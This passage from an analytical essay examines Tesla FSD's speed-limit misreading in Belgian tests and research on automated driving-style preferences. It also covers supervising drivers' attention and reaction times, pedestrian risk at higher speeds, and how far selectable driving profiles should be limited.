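FSD handled pedestrians and cyclists better than it handled speed limits. It was generally cautious and courteous towards both groups and often gave way appropriately, except on cycle streets, where it repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists although Belgian law forbids it. Even a car that yields to every pedestrian it detects can be going too fast to stop for one who steps out from behind a van.

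Tesla's own tests had produced much better results. In six other European cities, the car passed 196 of 199 tests on "living streets", which are low-speed zones where pedestrians have priority, and 649 of 652 in school zones. But a test counted as a failure only if the safety driver judged it necessary to take over, and a driver might not do so for a car going 26 km/h in a 20 km/h zone. The tests also ended in November 2025, and the software may have changed since then.

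Tesla didn't respond to questions from Reuters for the story published in Claims Journal as *Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). RDW said it would consider the report in its monitoring, and that conclusions require a thorough evaluation of all the information. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, which approved FSD in Belgium, called it "a learning system" and said the driver "remains 100% responsible".

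That last reply doesn't address the wrong display, which johanna.be compares to a passenger who keeps assuring the driver that the limit is 50. The driver can still read the roadside signs, and GoAuto (2026) reports that Tesla's manual warns against relying on the system alone to determine speed. She is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but the wrong display gives her a reason to believe it hasn't made one.

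### When a cautious setting uses the wrong limit

Neither johanna.be's summary nor the Reuters story gives the speed offset, the software version or the method for choosing road sections. The offset matters most, because the car could have averaged 44 km/h either because it took the limit to be 50 and had no offset, or because it correctly read 30 and the driver had set an offset of 50%. The wrong displays make the first explanation more likely, though both could have contributed.

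If the testers kept the same settings throughout, their results can't show how much of the speeding those settings caused. The testers could find out by driving the same sections with the offset at zero and Contextual Max Speed off, then turning them on one at a time. Readers also can't use the study to compare Sloth with Mad Max, since European cars have neither.

It does, however, show a weakness in any profile that relies on the detected limit. The highest speed a percentage setting allows is:

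maximum speed = detected limit × (1 + offset)

In a street where the real limit is 30 km/h, that gives:

| Detected limit | Setting | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | No offset | 30 km/h |
| 30 km/h | 50% above | 45 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 10% below | 45 km/h |
| 50 km/h | No offset | 50 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 50% above | 75 km/h |

If a car misreads a 30 km/h sign as 50, a driver who asks for 10% below the limit gets a maximum of 45 km/h, the same as a driver who asks for 50% above it in a car that reads the sign correctly. To guarantee 30 km/h despite this error, a cautious profile would have to stay 40% below every detected limit, and would then drive at 30 on roads where the limit really is 50. Sloth, which keeps the car under the limit in America, would have the same problem if it relied on the detected limit. It might still drive more slowly than Mad Max on the same street, but it couldn't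 guarantee that the car would stay within the legal limit.

The warning required by Regulation 171 fails at the same time, because it also depends on the detected limit. At 44 km/h in a zone the car has registered as 50, nothing triggers it. InsideEVs reports that European cars add a small question mark when the limit is uncertain and the display shows a best estimate. The mark helps only if the system flags the limit as uncertain.

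An absolute cap in km/h avoids this problem, but the 2024 text requires the car to keep the driver's maximum only if it is lower than both the old detected limit and the new one. Suppose the car correctly detects 30, the driver sets her maximum to 30, and the detected limit then jumps to 50, as it often did in Brussels. Her 30 isn't lower than the old limit, so the manufacturer can decide whether the maximum rises to 50. If she had set 29, the car would have had to keep it.

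## Experiments on the driving style passengers prefer

American Tesla owners choose among five profiles, while European owners get one fairly mild style. Offering a choice makes sense only if passengers want different styles and can tell which setting will give them the one they want. Developers often take a simpler view. Liu and colleagues, for example, expect people to want an automated car with a driving style much like their own.

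### Riding in a copy of yourself

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested that assumption on 15 students. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile simulated route, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. On a later day, they rode through parts of the route as passengers in four automated cars. One car replayed their own driving and one replayed another student's. The other two drove in an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had recorded. The students didn't know that one car was replaying their own driving, and the researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that they wouldn't recognize it.

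The researchers scored how defensive each style was, using measures such as headway, speed in turns, and the gap left when changing lanes. On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). They also tended to believe that this style was theirs. The style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they thought was their own, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their real style. Depending on the task, 46% to 67% of the students failed to pick out their own driving. One student, riding in a car that copied their own driving, said it left more room than they would have.

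Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. The students may also have liked a ride first and then assumed, because they liked it, that the driving was their own. Either way, a recording of someone's driving is a poor guide to what they want as a passenger.

The p-value makes the evidence for a general preference for caution look stronger than it is, because the test assumes that about 60 choices by 15 people are independent. Six of the 15 preferred their own style on every task. The difference was significant in only two of the four tasks, and in one of the others the students chose a more aggressive style than their own. That was probably because of the styles on offer, since several students had driven more defensively in that task than the "defensive" car.

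*Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, a 2022 study, found a similar result with a better simulator. In this moving simulator, 24 people experienced three automated styles, two recorded from human drivers and one generated by machine learning. According to Peng, whose thesis covers the same comparison, both thrill-seekers and people who avoid thrills found the defensive human style the most comfortable. If so, an assertive profile has to offer thrill-seekers something other than comfort, such as a faster journey.

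### MAVERIC: making a copy bolder or more cautious

Basu's students could choose only among four fixed styles. Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023), in *MAVERIC*, built a system that starts from a person's own style and adjusts it. It represents each driver by an embedding of just three numbers, and works as follows:

1. A network learns from 30 people driving on a simulated highway in light traffic. Given a driver's three numbers and the traffic ahead, it predicts that person's speed, following distance and lane changes. Training adjusts both the network and the numbers.
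2. Another part of the network uses the three numbers to predict the driver's score on a questionnaire about aggressive driving, which runs from 11 to 55. This gives the space of styles a direction that corresponds to aggressiveness.
3. When a new person drives, the network stays fixed and the system finds the three numbers that best fit their driving.
4. To make the copy bolder, the system moves those numbers along the aggressive direction until the predicted score has risen by 15 points. To make it more cautious, it lowers the score by 15.

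A driver with a score of 30 would get an Aggressive version with a score of 45 and a Cautious version with a score of 15. Conventional controllers carry out the predicted speeds and lane changes and enforce a safe following distance.

Schrum and colleagues tested this on 24 other people in a moving simulator. Those further along the aggressive direction drove faster (a correlation of 0.49), changed lanes more often and left less room when pulling in ahead of another car. Their minimum distance to the car in front didn't change significantly, perhaps because they could overtake instead of following closely. As in Zheng's experiments, a setting for assertiveness doesn't necessarily control following distance.

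More than 20% of Schrum's 24 participants preferred the Aggressive version to an exact copy of their own driving, and more than 25% preferred the Cautious one. Each group is only a handful of people, but the results support offering both more aggressive and more cautious styles. People who reported a fast driving style tended to rate Aggressive as more trustworthy than the copy, which seems to conflict with Basu's results. The roads may explain the difference. Schrum's participants were on a quiet highway, while the tasks where Basu's students clearly wanted more caution involved a car approaching fast in the next lane and a left turn at a junction.

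Personality also seemed to matter. More conscientious participants found the Cautious version more competent relative to the copy (a correlation of 0.71 in absolute value). But the published correlations have the same sign when the copy is compared with the Aggressive version. Unless the table contains an error, conscientious people were less impressed by copies of their own driving in general, and didn't specifically want caution. The paper also gives a p-value of 0.001 for a correlation of 0.16 between trust and perceived similarity, which looks doubtful because a correlation that small across 96 ratings would normally give about 0.12. Schrum and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and a company shouldn't use it to assign profiles by personality.

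### Do the differences between people last?

A profile that an owner selects once and leaves alone is useful only if the owner's preference is fairly stable. In *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving*, Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people on simulated automated drives and again a year later. Participants squeezed a lever whenever they felt uncomfortable, on a scale from 0 to 100. Discomfort in the two years correlated at 0.71 for an identical city drive and at 0.82 for a drive that repeatedly closed in on a truck, even though the car got much closer to the truck in the second year. Discomfort could therefore rise for nearly everyone while the same people remained the most sensitive.

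Some people hardly reacted, and seven of the 28 never touched the lever during the first city drive. Beggiato and colleagues recommend selectable profiles, or a car that adapts to discomfort as it happens. However, each drive had only one style, so the experiment doesn't show that the sensitive participants would have been happier with a gentler one. Approaches to red lights were among the most uncomfortable moments, which the researchers link to participants' doubt about whether the car had detected the light. A message on the screen might help more there than softer braking. Initial trust in automation predicted discomfort better than people's descriptions of their own driving did.

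### Imitating, asking and offering a menu

A developer can find out which driving style someone wants by copying their driving, asking them, or letting them try several settings. These methods can give different answers for the same person, because copying reproduces how they drive and a questionnaire captures how they see themselves. The students in Basu's study might well have asked for a car that drove like them and then disliked it.

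Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, more directly compared people's own driving with the style they choose for an automated car. Fourteen people drove a simulated highway, then rode in an automated car and adjusted its style on a screen. Whether they normally drove cautiously or aggressively, the settings they chose made the car slower and smoother than their own driving, with longer headways. Some of this difference comes from the software, since the car also kept closer to the centre of its lane, which wasn't among the listed settings, and a computer can easily steer more steadily than a person. The longer headways are better evidence of preference because participants could adjust the following distance.

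People can also ask for changes during a drive. *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control*, a 2024 study, tested a real vehicle that adjusted its driving to passengers' instructions. The takeover rate fell from 19.4% with default settings to 5.6% when instructions were direct, and from 36.1% to 8.3% when they were indirect. These percentages could come from as few as 36 trips per condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

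People can judge the styles on a menu by riding in them, but they can choose only from those the developer provides. A single choice may not suit a whole journey, because the gap between participants' own driving style and the style they preferred in Basu's experiment depended significantly on the task. Someone might want brisk driving on a motorway and extra caution at junctions, but Tesla doesn't promise that combination in any of its five profiles.

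### Interventions as a measure of satisfaction

Drivers also reveal their preferences when they override the car. Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, gave 17 Porsche employees a car for their commute for a week. The system controlled speed and following distance while the driver steered. Over 4,334 km, the drivers intervened 3,335 times, on average once every 1.7 minutes, and recorded spoken reasons for doing so.

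With each driver weighted equally, 53.7% of interventions were matters of personal preference, and 27.7% were for traffic situations the system wasn't designed to handle. Drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied (the correlation between satisfaction and interventions per minute was −0.60). The link was weaker and not statistically significant for interventions that the system's design made necessary, perhaps because drivers expected them.

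These drivers mostly wanted to go faster. The most common preference was for a different speed on a straight road, and in about 85% of those cases the driver went above the legal limit. This suggests that a general preference for caution doesn't extend to obeying every speed limit. It is still consistent with the simulator studies, because the system kept to the limit and the drivers might still have wanted it to drive more slowly than they did.

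In a follow-up, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, let the car learn from such corrections. When a driver used a pedal, the system planned a speed halfway between its own and the driver's for that place on the next run. If it had planned 70 km/h and the driver did 90, it would next try about 80. Changes to the set speed carried over in full. Forty-three regular users of driver assistance tried the fixed system and then the adaptive one on a simulated rural road:

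| | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speed (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Time with any intervention active | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| Time using the pedals | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Time with a changed set speed | 39.8% | 12.4% |

Forty of the 43 participants preferred the adaptive car's speeds. Everyone tried it second, though, so part of the improvement may come from practice. The fall in the last row is also partly due to how interventions were counted. Once the car had learned a set speed, driving at that speed no longer counted as an intervention. If the driver had chosen to speed, the car would keep speeding while the number of recorded interventions fell.

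A count of interventions also doesn't distinguish accelerator presses from braking. *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance* (Pan, Qin et al., 2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which defensive automation led people to press the accelerator and aggressive automation led them to brake. Switching an impatient driver from Chill to Hurry could therefore reduce interventions by removing the accelerator presses, even though the car would be driving faster.

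### Fewer interventions can mean less attention

In a supervised car, a style that suits the driver could improve safety if it spared them unnecessary takeovers, but it could also make them less ready for the necessary ones. On an average commute in Schwager's first study, drivers intervened about every 1.7 minutes. Without the interventions made out of preference, that would be about every 3.6 minutes. Drivers would still have to brake for a red light or to give way roughly four times per trip, because the system couldn't.

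Pan, Qin and colleagues also describe research in which a closer match to people's preferences went with more trust and fewer takeovers. But according to the studies reviewed in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers who trust automation more tend to watch the road less, and too much trust can impair their response in an emergency.

Evidence from real roads supports the concern about attention. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, followed 29 people who each drove a Volvo for four weeks. The drivers were more likely to do things like eat or use a phone when the car's steering and speed assistance was on. In two of the three groups, distraction while using the assistance increased in the second half of the month. The third group was distracted more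 than 30% of the time from the start, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which ran the study with MIT. That group drove more on highways, and Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) report in *Rinse and repeat* that its training had emphasised the system's benefits.

*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes a second experiment, in which 14 new users of Tesla's Autopilot learned over a month to answer its attention reminders sooner. The rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, but initial reminders rose by 26%, and the drivers looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the alerts. The drop in escalated warnings, taken alone, would have wrongly suggested that drivers were becoming more attentive.

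Drivers' attention doesn't always fall as soon as they start using automation. AAA Foundation (2023) found that partial automation at first increased drivers' workload, possibly because they were watching the road more closely. After several weeks of practice, their workload fell on undemanding roads. Schwager's second study, which put participants in a simulator for an hour, was too short to detect such a change.

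None of these attention studies varied the driving style, so they don't prove that a better match makes people less watchful. Researchers could test this by giving drivers the same system in either a matched or an unmatched style for several weeks, recording where they look, and then staging a hazard that the car fails to handle, on a test track. If drivers of the matched cars intervened less but braked just as quickly for the hazard, the safety argument would be much stronger.

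Even that test would cover only the rider. The preference experiments asked riders about comfort, trust and satisfaction, but did not survey other road users. When MAVERIC's Aggressive version pulled in closer to the cars it had overtaken, Schrum and colleagues counted the shorter gap as evidence that the setting worked. The overtaken cars were simulated, but on a real road their drivers might have had to brake.

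## What a more assertive setting costs other road users, and who should choose it

An assertive profile may drive faster, follow more closely and take smaller gaps. All three leave other people less room if something goes wrong, and the evidence is strongest for speed.

### Speed

In the Brussels tests, the Tesla averaged 44 km/h where it exceeded the 30 km/h limit. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in front of two cars, one travelling at each of those speeds. Both take one second to react and then brake at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road:

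| | Car at 30 km/h | Car at 44 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered while reacting | 8.3 m | 12.2 m |
| Braking distance | 5.0 m | 10.7 m |
| Total stopping distance | 13.3 m | 22.9 m |
| Speed after 13.3 m | 0 | 42 km/h |

The faster car has only just begun to brake when it reaches the point where the slower one has stopped. Software may react sooner than a person, but even if both cars braked instantly, the faster one would still be doing 32 km/h where the slower one stopped.

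*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) uses 202 crashes to estimate how impact speed affects injuries. Its formulas give an average pedestrian, hit at 42 km/h by a vehicle of average height, a 37% chance of serious or fatal injury and a 3% chance of death. The data exclude children under 16, so these figures may not apply on a street near a school.

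The risk from extra speed also depends on the vehicle's height. As the impact speed rises from 24 to 56 km/h, the risk of serious injury goes from 9% to 52% for a car of typical height and from 11% to 91% for a typical pickup truck. A profile that adds the same speed to every model would therefore add more risk on a tall one.

Researchers agree more about a pedestrian's risk of death at high speeds than at low ones. According to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Road traffic injuries* (2026), a pedestrian is 4.5 times as likely to die when hit at 65 km/h as at 50 km/h. Monfort and Mueller's formulas give almost the same ratio, 4.4. But at 32 km/h, IIHS's summary of their study, *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), puts the risk of death at 1%, while a meta-analysis cited in *Effect of reducing the posted speed limit to 30 km per hour* puts it at 5%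 at 30 km/h.

Speed also makes crashes more frequent. Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, combined studies of roads where the authorities had changed the speed limit or its enforcement. Two formulas fitted the results well:

deaths after / deaths before = (new average speed / old average speed)^5.5

deaths after / deaths before = e^(0.08 × change in km/h)

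For crashes that injure someone, the exponent in the first formula is 3.9 and the coefficient in the second is 0.06. If average speed rises from 80 to 88 km/h, roughly equivalent to driving 5 mph over a 50 mph limit, the formulas predict 69% to 90% more deaths and 45% to 62% more injury crashes. WHO gives a simpler rule, that each 1% increase in average speed raises the risk of a fatal crash by 4%, or about 46% for the same change. That rule comes from an earlier model, and the Global Road Safety Facility's *Speed Management Tool* describes the model by Elvik's group as the most recent version.

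For an increase from 30 to 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, the first formula predicts about eight times as many deaths and the second about three times as many. Neither figure is reliable, because the slowest traffic in the data averaged around 46 km/h.

These estimates describe all the traffic on a road, whereas a profile changes how one car drives. Elvik and colleagues reanalysed three Australian studies of individual drivers and found a relationship of the same shape, perhaps slightly weaker. Those studies didn't control for what kind of person drives fast, so some of the effect may come from the driver rather than the speed. The combined studies of speed limits and enforcement have less of this problem.

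Elvik's group suggests that speed may matter more as cars improve, because a car with emergency braking might avoid a collision at 50 km/h but not at 55, where an older car would have crashed at both speeds. The same could apply to driving software that detects a pedestrian early enough to stop from the legal speed but not from the higher speed its profile allows.

### Following distance and cutting in

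If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, they need the same braking distance. The follower needs extra room only for the distance it covers before it starts to brake:

gap needed = speed × follower's reaction time

The gap between the cars equals speed × headway, and the follower travels speed × reaction time before it brakes. Speed cancels out, so the follower avoids a crash only if its headway is longer than its reaction time.

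Suppose a supervised car follows another at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) with a headway of one second. The car ahead makes an emergency stop, the software fails to detect it, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to brake. If both cars brake at 7 metres per second squared, the gap is 15 metres too short, and her car hits the one ahead while going 10.5 metres per second (38 km/h) faster. With a two-second headway, she would have stopped with 15 metres to spare.

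The software normally does the braking, and if it reacts in half a second, a one-second headway is enough. The driver is there to brake when the software doesn't react. But if the car ahead makes an emergency stop, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react can't prevent a crash at a one-second headway, even if she is watching the road. Most braking is much gentler than that, so an owner could use a profile with this headway for years without discovering the problem.

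Assuming that both cars can brake equally hard is also optimistic. If the car ahead can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the follower at only 6, the follower needs another 19 metres at this speed, or about 0.6 seconds more headway.

Cutting in shortens the following distance of the driver behind. Suppose two cars are driving at 30 metres per second with a 60-metre gap, and a five-metre car merges into the middle. This leaves 27.5 metres, or about 0.9 seconds, in front of the merging car and behind it. The driver behind had a safe two-second headway and has lost more than half of it because of a setting chosen in another car. To get the full gap back, she would have to drive 1 metre per second slower than the merging car for more than half a minute. Merging traffic often has to use gaps like this, but an assertive profile will use more of them.

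### How quickly supervising drivers react

An allowance of 1.5 seconds is fairly modest. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023) gives 0.8 to 1.3 seconds for manual drivers braking in an urgent, unexpected situation. It also reviews an experiment in which the assistance system failed to respond to a braking car ahead, and drivers took 1.0 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than in manual driving. Adding the two ranges gives 1.8 to 2.8 seconds. But another study it reviews found that drivers who had experience with a system and knew its limits could react as quickly as in manual driving.

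The new experiment in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* tested steering in a simulator, where 32 people supervised a car that drifted into the oncoming lane on a bend. They took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to steer, partly because they had to put their hands back on the wheel, and none of them stayed in their lane. The experiment shows that a driver can react within two seconds and still be too late, though it didn't measure braking.

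Studies of cars that ask the driver to take over give a wider range. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports an average of 2.72 seconds across one collection of studies, and its own calculation from four manufacturers' records gives 1.14 seconds. A long tail of drivers take much longer than these averages. These drivers were responding to a request, however, and a supervised system can fail without making one because it hasn't detected the hazard either. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) calls this a silent failure.

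For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected real-road recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of supervised cars. In 2,031 of the cases they reviewed, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, time-to-collision fell lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. The conflict typically took about two seconds to resolve.

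Drivers therefore need room to brake as well as time to react. In cases where the driver braked, average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Those 1.2 seconds aren't a reaction time, because many drivers had started braking before the system switched off and the recordings don't show when they noticed the danger.

Wang and Zhou also examined 749 of the more dangerous takeovers. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle in its path. In about 30% of those 323, the vehicle was visible on video but was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or didn't match them. These cases resemble the silent failure in the headway example, although the recordings don't show which component was at fault. The study doesn't compare profiles, so it doesn't show how many of these drivers had chosen a short following distance.

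### A knob for crash ethics

Writers on the ethics of driverless cars have already debated whether users should control the risk to others. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes a control for crashes that are bound to harm someone. Its three settings are altruistic, which favours people outside the car; impartial, which counts everyone equally; and egoistic, which favours the passengers.

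In a more detailed version, the user gives the passenger's life a weight between 0 and 1, and the rest goes to the other person. The car multiplies each weight by the chance of death and chooses the smaller result. Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 70% chance of killing a pedestrian:

| Weight on passenger | Swerve | Stay on course | Car's choice |
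|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | Swerve |
| 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | Stay on course |

A small change in the weight can therefore change who is more likely to die. At a weight of 0.95, the car would take an action certain to kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt this would be legal. They want the law to limit how selfish a setting can be, and they argue that a manufacturer that allows an illegal setting should share liability. They also expect selfish settings to raise the user's insurance premium.

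Their case for choice is mainly legal. Many legal systems excuse people who harm someone else to escape serious danger to themselves, if they cannot avoid the danger any other way and the harm is proportionate. A passenger who set the knob might have that defence, but a programmer, who is in no danger, might not. They also worry that if the law required impartial cars, many people would refuse to use them, even though such cars could be safer than human drivers.

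This defence doesn't extend to assertive merging, because the person who chooses Mad Max is usually trying to save time rather than protect her own life. Contissa and colleagues themselves think that when the passenger isn't in danger, the knob should have no effect and the car should minimise deaths. Their suggestions about insurance and the manufacturer's liability apply much better to assertive driving, since an insurer could charge more for miles driven in an assertive profile.

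### Merging as a prisoner's dilemma

Gogoll and Müller argued in 2017 that the law should impose one ethics setting on every car, because personal settings create a prisoner's dilemma in which each person does better by choosing selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off. According to Contissa and colleagues' summary, Gogoll and Müller hold that personal settings lead to results society doesn't want, while a setting that minimises harm is in everyone's interest.

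Their example involves three people in two cars, where only one car's occupants can survive. If both cars are set to minimise deaths, the person travelling alone dies. If both have selfish settings, and each is equally likely to save its own occupants, one or two people die, 1.5 on average. Someone who doesn't know which seat she will occupy has a one-in-three chance of dying under the first setting and a one-in-two chance under the selfish one.

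The argument can be adapted to merging. Suppose an assertive setting saves its user 20 seconds on a trip but costs the other driver the equivalent of 30 seconds in braking, delay and added risk. These numbers are invented. Each cell gives A's result, then B's:

| | B patient | B assertive |
|---|---|---|
| A patient | 0, 0 | −30, +20 |
| A assertive | +20, −30 | −10, −10 |

Car A gains 20 seconds by choosing the assertive setting, whatever car B does, and the same is true for B. But if both choose it, each loses 10 seconds compared with both choosing the patient setting. A rule that required the patient setting would help both.

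The result depends on how much time the other driver loses. If the loss were 10 seconds instead of 30, two assertive drivers would each gain 10 seconds and there would be no dilemma. Nobody seems to have measured this loss for any commercial profile. If two assertive cars sometimes refused to give way and crashed, the bottom-right cell might be −60 for each. A would then do better to be patient when B is assertive, losing 30 instead of 60. In this game, known as chicken, a driver benefits from convincing others that her car won't yield.

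Everyday driving style also differs from crash ethics in ways the table can't show. An unavoidable choice between lives is very rare, but a car chooses a speed and a gap all the time, so researchers can measure the consequences and regulators can correct a bad rule. Some parts of a style, such as gentle braking when nobody is behind, don't harm other people, so a single compulsory style would remove harmless choices along with harmful ones.

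Drivers on a motorway might accept a common rule because each of them gains from the others' patience. This reasoning doesn't extend to someone who only walks, since she has no setting to give up and nothing to gain from faster cars. That makes the case for protecting her stronger, but the case rests on her claim that others should not put her at risk rather than on a bargain between drivers.

People may also be less selfish than the prisoner's dilemma assumes. In a representative German survey by Krügel, participants were willing to accept some risk to themselves to benefit other road users. The survey used ordinary traffic situations, so it is more relevant here than questions about who should die. However, people may answer a survey more generously than they drive when they are late.

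*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and compulsory settings and argues for having none. That isn't possible for driving style. Even a car with no style menu has to follow at some distance and accept gaps in traffic above some minimum size, so its developer has already chosen a style.

### The case for letting people choose

Timid driving causes problems too. A car that joins a motorway too slowly makes others brake, and one that doesn't pass a parked truck blocks the road. In the simulations by Distelzweig and colleagues, every planner did worse among cautious cars than among aggressive ones. In 2021, one owner's Tesla got stuck behind a truck and cones on its two milder settings but not on Assertive. These problems are reasons to make every profile competent at merging and passing obstacles, but solving them doesn't require a profile that speeds.

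Differences in taste are a better reason for offering several styles. No single style suited everyone in the preference experiments, and a regulator has little reason to overrule a preference that affects only the people in the car.

Supporters of choice can also point out that drivers already decide how to drive. If a car offers only a cautious mode, some owners will switch it off and drive faster than any profile would. If 30 out of 100 owners did this and caused twice as much harm per mile as the cautious mode, total harm would be 70 + 60 = 130 units. If those 30 instead used an assertive mode that causes 1.5 times as much harm as the cautious one, the total would fall to 115. But each cautious user who switched to the assertive mode would add half a unit, so 30 such switches would cancel the benefit.

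These figures are invented too, but a company could replace them with real ones. It would need to know what people did before they chose the assertive profile and whether they would drive manually without it. Without those data, neither side can claim that offering the profile makes the roads safer or more dangerous overall.

Drivers already choose how they drive, but that doesn't justify every choice. They can legally accelerate briskly, for example, but not pick their own speed limit. It's possible to respect their freedom without offering them settings for things they have no right to do.

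### Limiting the menu

A sensible approach would let riders choose how the car feels and use public rules to limit how much risk it may impose on others. There are several ways to do this, some with better evidence than others.

Keeping every profile within the legal speed has by far the best support. The studies combined by Elvik and colleagues tested almost exactly this kind of change, since a lower limit or stricter enforcement slows traffic without altering the road. *Speed and Speeding* (2026) reports that city-wide 30 km/h limits reduced road deaths by an average of 37% while hardly affecting travel times. According to ETSC's *New evidence strengthens the case for 30 km/h limits* (2025), crashes involving motor vehicles fell by 11% in the first year on Amsterdam roads where the city cut the limit from 50 to 30 km/h, though other changes in the city could have contributed to that drop.

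In *Exploring the heterogeneity in impacts of 30 km/h speed interventions*, Ambros, Šípek and colleagues found that crashes fell more where cities used traffic calming (physical measures such as humps) than where they only put up signs. Software that obeyed the limit could slow a car without a hump if it had the correct limit, which the car in Brussels often lacked. The benefit might be smaller while only a few cars obey, because the evidence comes from slowing all traffic, and drivers behind a single car keeping to the limit may try to overtake it.

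The physics and the reaction-time studies give good support for a fixed minimum gap, but none of the studies above tested whether such a rule reduces crashes. A two-second minimum would give enough time to a supervisor who needs 1.5 seconds to react, but not to the slowest drivers. It would also reduce the capacity of busy roads, since a lane of five-metre cars at 108 km/h can carry at most about 3,090 vehicles an hour with one-second gaps and about 1,660 with two-second gaps. Developers should set a separate minimum for the gap the car leaves behind it when it merges, because a limit on following distance alone wouldn't protect the driver there.

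A menu restricted to comfort would let people choose how gently the car accelerates, brakes and corners. It would exclude settings like Crisp-Drive's Aggressive mode, which works partly by lowering the penalty for a collision. The preference experiments suggest that passengers would value such a menu, but they are evidence about satisfaction, not safety. Developers would also have to check that a comfort setting changes only comfort, because in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the smoothest style left less room ahead than the harshest one. Some drivers would still want to go faster, as did most of the Porsche commuters who overrode their car's speed on straight roads.

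A separate speed cap can still limit the car's speed when the car misreads a sign. But the cap protects other people only if the driver sets it, so every profile should also keep the car within the legal limit. No study discussed here measures how many drivers would set a cap, or whether those who did would have fewer crashes.

Reporting crashes by profile would show whether the other limits work, though it wouldn't prevent crashes by itself. The reports would have to include the miles driven in each profile on each type of road. Suppose a calm profile has one crash per million miles and an assertive one has 1.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 80 million miles in each profile, enough for about 80 crashes in the calm one and 120 in the assertive one.

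Researchers could get an answer sooner by studying near misses. Wang and Zhou's recordings already include speed, the gap ahead and the moment the driver took over, so adding the selected profile would let researchers compare how often each profile leaves the driver less than two seconds from a collision. To measure the risk to people outside the car, a company would also have to record how often the driver behind brakes hard after its car cuts in, and how close its car passes to pedestrians and cyclists.
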